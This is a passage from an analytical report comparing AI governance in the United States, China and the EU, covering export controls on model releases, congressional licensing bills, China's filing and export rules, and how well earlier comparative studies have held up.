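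Tillipman adds a second source of pressure that would work even without export controls. The leading developers sell to the federal government, and an agency can make participation in the framework a condition of a contract or give extra credit for it. One precedent is FedRAMP, a federal security programme for cloud services, which began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and was later written into statute. Developers had also seen that a dispute with the government could put their business with it at risk. Earlier in 2026, a contract dispute led the government to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology, though a court temporarily blocked both measures.

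The text of the order, by contrast, gives no agency the power to hold back a release. The Congressional Research Service concluded on 9 July, after the export controls had been imposed and lifted, that the order stops short of licensing, and it warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praises the order for not requiring "a federal permission slip" for every model. But that statement dates from the day of the signing, so it does not account for what happened on 12 June. The center's expert, Kristian Stout, did predict the problem, saying that a review based on classified benchmarks is the kind of arrangement that can "grow teeth later".

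The critics have the stronger case for the most capable closed models, but the evidence consists of only two episodes within a month. One of them concerned models already on sale, which makes it closer to a recall than to a refused licence. Also, no company has tested the arrangement by ignoring a request or getting a court to rule on whether export law covers such requests. The label is wrong for everyone else. A developer of ordinary chatbots or open models can release them in the United States without any federal official knowing, but would probably need a filing number in China.

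The legal consequences of a breach vary widely. Stan reports that companies accepted January 2027 dates for control standards and board reviews, but these dates are as unenforceable as the September accord behind them. Wilfully breaking an export control is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. State laws fall between these extremes. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones, but neither state can make a developer wait for approval.

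### Bills in Congress

Three bills would replace this improvisation with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Status | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | New bill | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
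| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised bill | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

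MONITOR would create a full licence. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the administration already does, though it would also give developers the written procedure they now lack. SAFE goes furthest overall. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The Commerce Secretary's new emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months to start.

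It is uncertain whether either bill will pass. SAFE has one Republican backer, and FRONTIER has lost Republican support since July. Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored FRONTIER's original version, which aimed to spare companies a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He has not formally joined the revised version. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

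### China's draft export controls

China has begun to build its own export control. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export the state bans or restricts. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence, which the authorities can refuse. The objection that ministries cannot create licences would not apply here, because this licence would be based on State Council regulations.

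*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires a company to register before it exports any listed technology, whether by selling the rights, licensing them for use abroad or coming under foreign control itself. This duty took effect at once, although the list was open for comment until 15 November. The procedure is separate from the CAC's registration of apps. The company states who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price, and the announcement mentions no power to refuse registration.

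Yet within a week a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the post could not be verified and that neither company promptly answered Reuters. If the wording is accurate, the export registration is ambiguous in the same way as the CAC filing, because a company supplies information and receives permission.

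The post also gives thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the world's top ten. California uses the same figure for training operations. Models trained on what China classes as "core data" could not leave China at all. China's filing rules are not based on computing power, so these thresholds would be a new kind of trigger there, aimed at the most capable models.

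The American control cut off access to an online service. Beijing's draft instead covers transfers of the model itself and lets foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains. In July, Reuters had reported that officials were discussing a broader control that would limit overseas access to the most advanced models. The commerce ministry also promises simplified licensing for open-source releases and exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The control therefore applies to an open model only before its first upload.

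## What the comparative studies conclude

Most comparisons of the Chinese, European and American rules date from 2024 and 2025, before the US government took a model off the market and before the EU postponed its high-risk duties. Some of their findings therefore describe law that no longer applies. Their conclusions also differ, especially on whether the Chinese system is strict.

### Which risks the rules name

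The most detailed comparison is *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). Its team read eight government documents and 16 company policies line by line and noted every risk they mention. The team grouped the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 categories, then merged those into 16 broader categories and finally into four. The table gives counts out of the 45 categories.

| Rules | Risk categories |
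|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures alone | 20 |
| China: all five documents | 23 |
| EU: AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation, including recitals | 23 |
| EU: AI Act, mandatory requirements only | 7 |
| US: Biden's Executive Order 14110 | 20 in a caption, 16 in the text |

China seems to regulate about three times as many kinds of risk as the EU if the comparison leaves out recitals, the non-binding opening passages that explain an EU law's aims.

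Part of that lead comes from how the team counted. The seven for the AI Act appear to cover only its banned and high-risk uses, and the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, with its four named risks, did not exist yet. The 20 for the Interim Measures may be too high, because the team attributes a passage on sensitive uses such as medical information and automated control to "the law itself", but the wording resembles TC260's technical document, not the Measures. The team also missed at least one provision when it treated harm to workers as a risk that only the American order mentions, since the recommendation rules in its Chinese set protect workers whose schedules are set by algorithms.

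### Does a longer list mean more protection?

The AIR team writes that wider coverage is "not necessarily a good thing", and it describes Chinese pressure on companies to avoid categories of output such as "undermining national unity" as censorship.

TC260's list of 31 risks gives a rough idea of how political the Chinese assessment is. The eight risks under "socialist core values" make up about a quarter of the list but get 35% of the test questions allocated to particular risks (400 of 1,130). Some of those questions concern terrorism and pornography, which most governments object to. None of the 31 risks concerns what a model could help someone build, or what it might do without human control.

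China deals with dangerous capabilities in documents separate from its filing rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a national safety governance framework and a set of emergency guidelines, both updated in September 2025. The guidelines ask providers of generative AI to prepare for emergencies, monitor for them, act quickly and review their response afterwards, but a company doesn't need to pass a test on any of this to get its filing number. AIR 2024 is little help in comparing the three systems on this point because it leaves out the policies in which companies explain how they check a model for biological or cyber risks before release.

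*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) discusses why the lists differ. In their account, the Chinese Communist Party sees politically unacceptable content produced at scale as the greatest threat, but wants leadership in AI enough to compromise on control. The EU imports the technology and uses regulation to shape what others design. The United States wants to control development abroad and to know what domestic models can do.

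The paper summarises a one-day workshop at Google in October 2023, so it is informed opinion more than measurement. Its American part is based on Biden's order, but the paper has still aged well because Trump's order of June 2026 is also meant to find out what the strongest American models can do.

### Is the Chinese system strict?

China's generative AI rules are commonly seen as strict. The AIR team calls them "relatively restrictive" because generative AI services need a government licence, and Zhang reports that industry experts expected the rules to hold back Chinese innovation.

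Zhang thinks this misreads the law's purpose. She draws on the legal theorist Richard McAdams's idea that a law can change behaviour without punishment, by showing people what others expect and helping them coordinate. She argues this matters especially in China, where officials and judges answer to their superiors and, when a law is vague, look for signs of what the leadership wants. A text that several agencies had to agree on is a more credible sign than a statement from one of them. So when the CAC's demanding draft of April 2023 was reissued in July with the backing of six more agencies and many duties softened, companies and local governments could conclude that the supporters of growth had won.

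Zhang argues that the protection is weak. For example, the Measures forbid companies to infringe intellectual property when they process training data, but never define infringement. The state also has little reason to be strict, since it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys from them. When Zhang wrote in 2024, nobody had used the new AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company liable for infringement. The courts were also friendly to the industry. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture that a user had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which American authorities had typically refused to do.

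Zhang cites Baidu's founder, Robin Li, who said in January 2024 that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, of which about 40 had regulatory approval. She sees a gap in oversight, because the Measures don't cover models that companies use internally or sell to other businesses. The figures are also consistent with a strict system in which many models were still waiting for approval.

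The record since then mostly supports her on leniency towards industry. The known penalties have been mild, and the number of filed services has grown quickly. In *China's AI Policies*, a 2026 draft report, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face since the start of 2025, and found 15 Chinese and four American. The filing rules have not stopped Chinese companies from building large models. But the count is weak evidence about the effect of filing, since publishing weights probably doesn't require a filing, and it leaves out the closed models that American companies prefer.

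Zhang's claim about licensing has held up less well. Lawyers told her in December 2023 that many companies no longer needed a licence and could register with a local office instead, but the full filing continued, and registration became the route for apps that call a model already on file.

"Little protection" is also less true of Chinese AI rules as a whole than it was in 2024. Since then China has added the labelling measures and rules on AI companions, and in April 2026 ten departments issued a trial guideline on ethics review. The guideline requires organisations working on AI to set up review committees, and requires outside experts to review systems that could sway public opinion or affect people's emotions, according to *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a University of Turku post by the researcher Xiaotong Sun. How much the public gains depends on enforcement. The cases that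 the market regulator published in February 2026 include action against people who had made counterfeit DeepSeek websites, which protects DeepSeek as well as users.

Nobody in this debate calls China lenient on political content. Zhang describes a split approach, with tight control of information and a light touch elsewhere. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, adds that the Party's information controls are part of the models themselves, so they can affect foreign users too. The "strict" and "lenient" camps are therefore mostly describing different parts of one system. A company launching a chatbot has to satisfy officials about what the chatbot says on Chinese politics, but it meets much less resistance over what the model might enable someone to do. The 2025 standard dropped the earlier passage on extreme risks, which fits Zhang's warning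 that a government focused on content and growth may notice other dangers too late.

### What each could learn

In the law review article *AI Governance in China*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) address most of their advice to China. They find that Chinese enforcement focuses more on controlling AI operators than on protecting users, that it rarely punishes platforms, and that the rules require less of deployers (organisations that use an AI system) than of providers. They argue that China should copy the EU by covering deployers and their employees, and by avoiding the unacceptable risks of AI in court decisions. They also want more self-regulation by industry and more power for local regulators.

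The advice to protect more people follows from their findings, but the advice to self-regulate fits them less well. Chinese companies already write their own test questions and grade the answers, so if the authorities rarely punish anyone, more self-regulation would probably leave users worse off. It would make more sense if the goal were to loosen political control rather than to protect users.

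The CAC runs China's filing system but shares the rule-making with other bodies, although Wang and colleagues also describe the structure as centralised in a single agency. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the registers in China and the United Kingdom, lists four issuing bodies for the recommendation rules, three for deep synthesis and seven for the Interim Measures. Provincial offices already check filings first and handle registrations, which is some of the delegation that Wang and colleagues recommend. The 2025 Chinese standard requires a new assessment after each important update, and American officials now test some models before release, so the contrast that Wang and colleagues draw between Chinese assessment before launch and Western risk management afterwards is now less sharp.

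Advice to borrow from China is rarer. Zhang cites an article in which Sheehan argues that the United States could learn from China's habit of regulating one use of AI at a time and revising as it goes. The registry would be the most concrete thing to copy. According to Jernite and colleagues, a company filing a language model tells the CAC the model's size, its architecture, the sources of its training data and the ratio of domestic to foreign data. The regulator therefore knows something about what companies have built before it writes the next rule. Neither registry comparison uses outcome data to test whether this has made Chinese rules better.

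Jernite and colleagues name state transparency laws, such as California's AB 2013, as the nearest American equivalent. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging that law and Colorado's AI Act in court. The draft describes compliance so far as often a formality, citing OpenAI's summary of its training data. AB 2013 is meant to inform the public, whereas the more revealing parts of a Chinese filing go to the state.

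### Bradford's three models

In the best-known description of the three systems, the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls America market-driven, Europe rights-driven and China state-led. Her scheme helps explain China's filing trigger based on public opinion, Europe's ban on social scoring, and a US federal policy that long relied on companies' promises. The University of Turku post finds that all three systems still broadly fit these descriptions through early 2026.

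The same post reports a critique by Wenlong Li, who argues that the labels hide competing interests inside each country, the gap between written rules and enforcement, and the way industry and regulation shape each other. China is the clearest case:

- Sheehan traces parts of the Chinese rules to investigative journalists and to ideas that companies promoted.
- Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, reject the picture of a purely top-down system and describe central and local governments that collaborate with business.
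- Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven* summarises research in which companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek help to set the limits through self-regulation and commercial strategy.
- Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, call China a hybrid, with central guidance like the EU's and local competition like America's.

This evidence shows that "state-led" is a poor guide to how a particular rule came about, or to why the final Interim Measures were so much softer than the draft, though it doesn't show that companies can overrule the CAC. Calling the US "market-driven" has the opposite problem, since a market-driven government would not be expected to cut the public off from a commercial model, as Washington did in June 2026.

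Attempts to confirm the scheme with numbers have added little. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, counted themes in policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and found the same three types. For instance, binding legislation made up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents. But the result depends on which documents are included, and a government can mention a principle often without acting on it. Du recommends combining Europe's rights protections, America's focus on innovation and China's strategic planning, but these often conflict, for example when a safeguard delays a launch.

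### Are the three converging?

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (May 2026) argues that American federal policy has moved closer to the Chinese model. Since its AI Action Plan of 2025, the Trump administration has tried to influence the whole industry, mainly in the name of beating China. The export controls on Anthropic's models, which came a month after the paper, are better evidence for its argument than anything available when it was published. Jernite and colleagues supply another example, the federal procurement standards that now require language models to be "truth-seeking and ideologically neutral". These standards regulate what models output, although they apply only to what the government buys.

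Other comparisons from the same months find no such shift. The second part of the University of Turku post still treats the United States as market-driven, and cites a White House framework from March 2026 that opposes creating a federal AI regulator. Jernite and colleagues see similar ambitions in the two countries but different means of control. The studies disagree partly because they examine different things. CERRE looks at the state's power over companies, while the Turku post looks mostly at legislation, and a government can put heavy pressure on a few developers without passing an AI law.

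Europe has moved towards lighter rules. The Commission expected its package of amendments to AI, privacy and other digital laws to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Parliament and the member states accepted the delay to the high-risk duties but restored some obligations that the Commission had wanted to drop. China added AI to its Cybersecurity Law with effect from January 2026, which was AI's first appearance in national law, according to the Turku post.

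The case for convergence is strongest for regulatory tools. China and the EU both require visible and hidden labels, China and the United States both have officials test some models before public release, and computing thresholds may soon matter in all three. The case is much weaker for aims, since the Chinese tests are largely about speech and the American ones about cyberattacks. Companies also have different ways to challenge the rules. xAI can ask a judge to strike down a state AI law, whereas a Chinese company whose filing stalls may not get written reasons.

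### Outdated law and missing outcomes

Several of these studies rest on rules that governments have since revoked, postponed or replaced.

| Study | What it relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 | Executive Order 14110 for its whole US count; TC260's 2024 document for China | Trump revoked the order in January 2025; a national standard followed the document in November 2025 |
| Christodorescu and colleagues | Executive Order 14110 for US priorities | Revoked |
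| Chun and colleagues | Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047, then awaiting signature | Order revoked; the governor vetoed the bill |
| Zhang | An EU AI Act that would soon impose heavy duties before launch | High-risk duties postponed |
| Wang and colleagues | Reporting and certification for high-risk systems in the EU and US | EU duties postponed; Colorado cut back its rules |
| Du | Documents up to 2024, including Executive Order 14110 | Order revoked |

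The findings about the US have held up least well, though NIST's voluntary risk management framework, on which Biden's order partly drew, remains in place. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) still calls it a de facto global reference standard. Zhang's argument that lenient rules give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European ones has also weakened, because the EU has postponed some of the burden she expected.

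Newer studies will correct the dates, but a larger weakness will remain because most of this research compares texts. The AIR team found that the user policies of DeepSeek and Baidu cover more than 90% of the risk categories in the Interim Measures. That overlap does not establish compliance, because a user policy mainly lists what customers must not do and does not show what either company's chatbot will produce. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (August 2026) has a column for implementation status and limitations, but its entry for the Interim Measures gives the date they took effect and notes that seven authorities issued a binding measure.

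Zhang comes closer to measuring effects because she looked at approvals and court decisions and interviewed lawyers, but she wrote within a year of the Measures taking effect. A better study would follow a group of applicants through the filing process, including those that gave up, or compare how the Chinese and foreign versions of one company's model answer the same questions.
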